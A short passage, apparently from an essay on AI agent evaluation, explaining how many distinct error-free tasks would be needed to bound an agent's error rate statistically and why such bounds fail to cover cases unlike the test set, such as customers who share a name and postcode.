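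Repeating the same tasks would hardly help. To show that an agent's error rate was below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 different tasks without an error. Showing that it was below 58 per 100,000, the rate of wrong-patient orders that Adelman and colleagues estimated for four hospitals, would take about 5,200. Even then, the bound would hold only for work that resembles the test. If no two customers in the tasks shared a name and postcode, 5,200 successes would provide almost no evidence of how the agent handles two who do.
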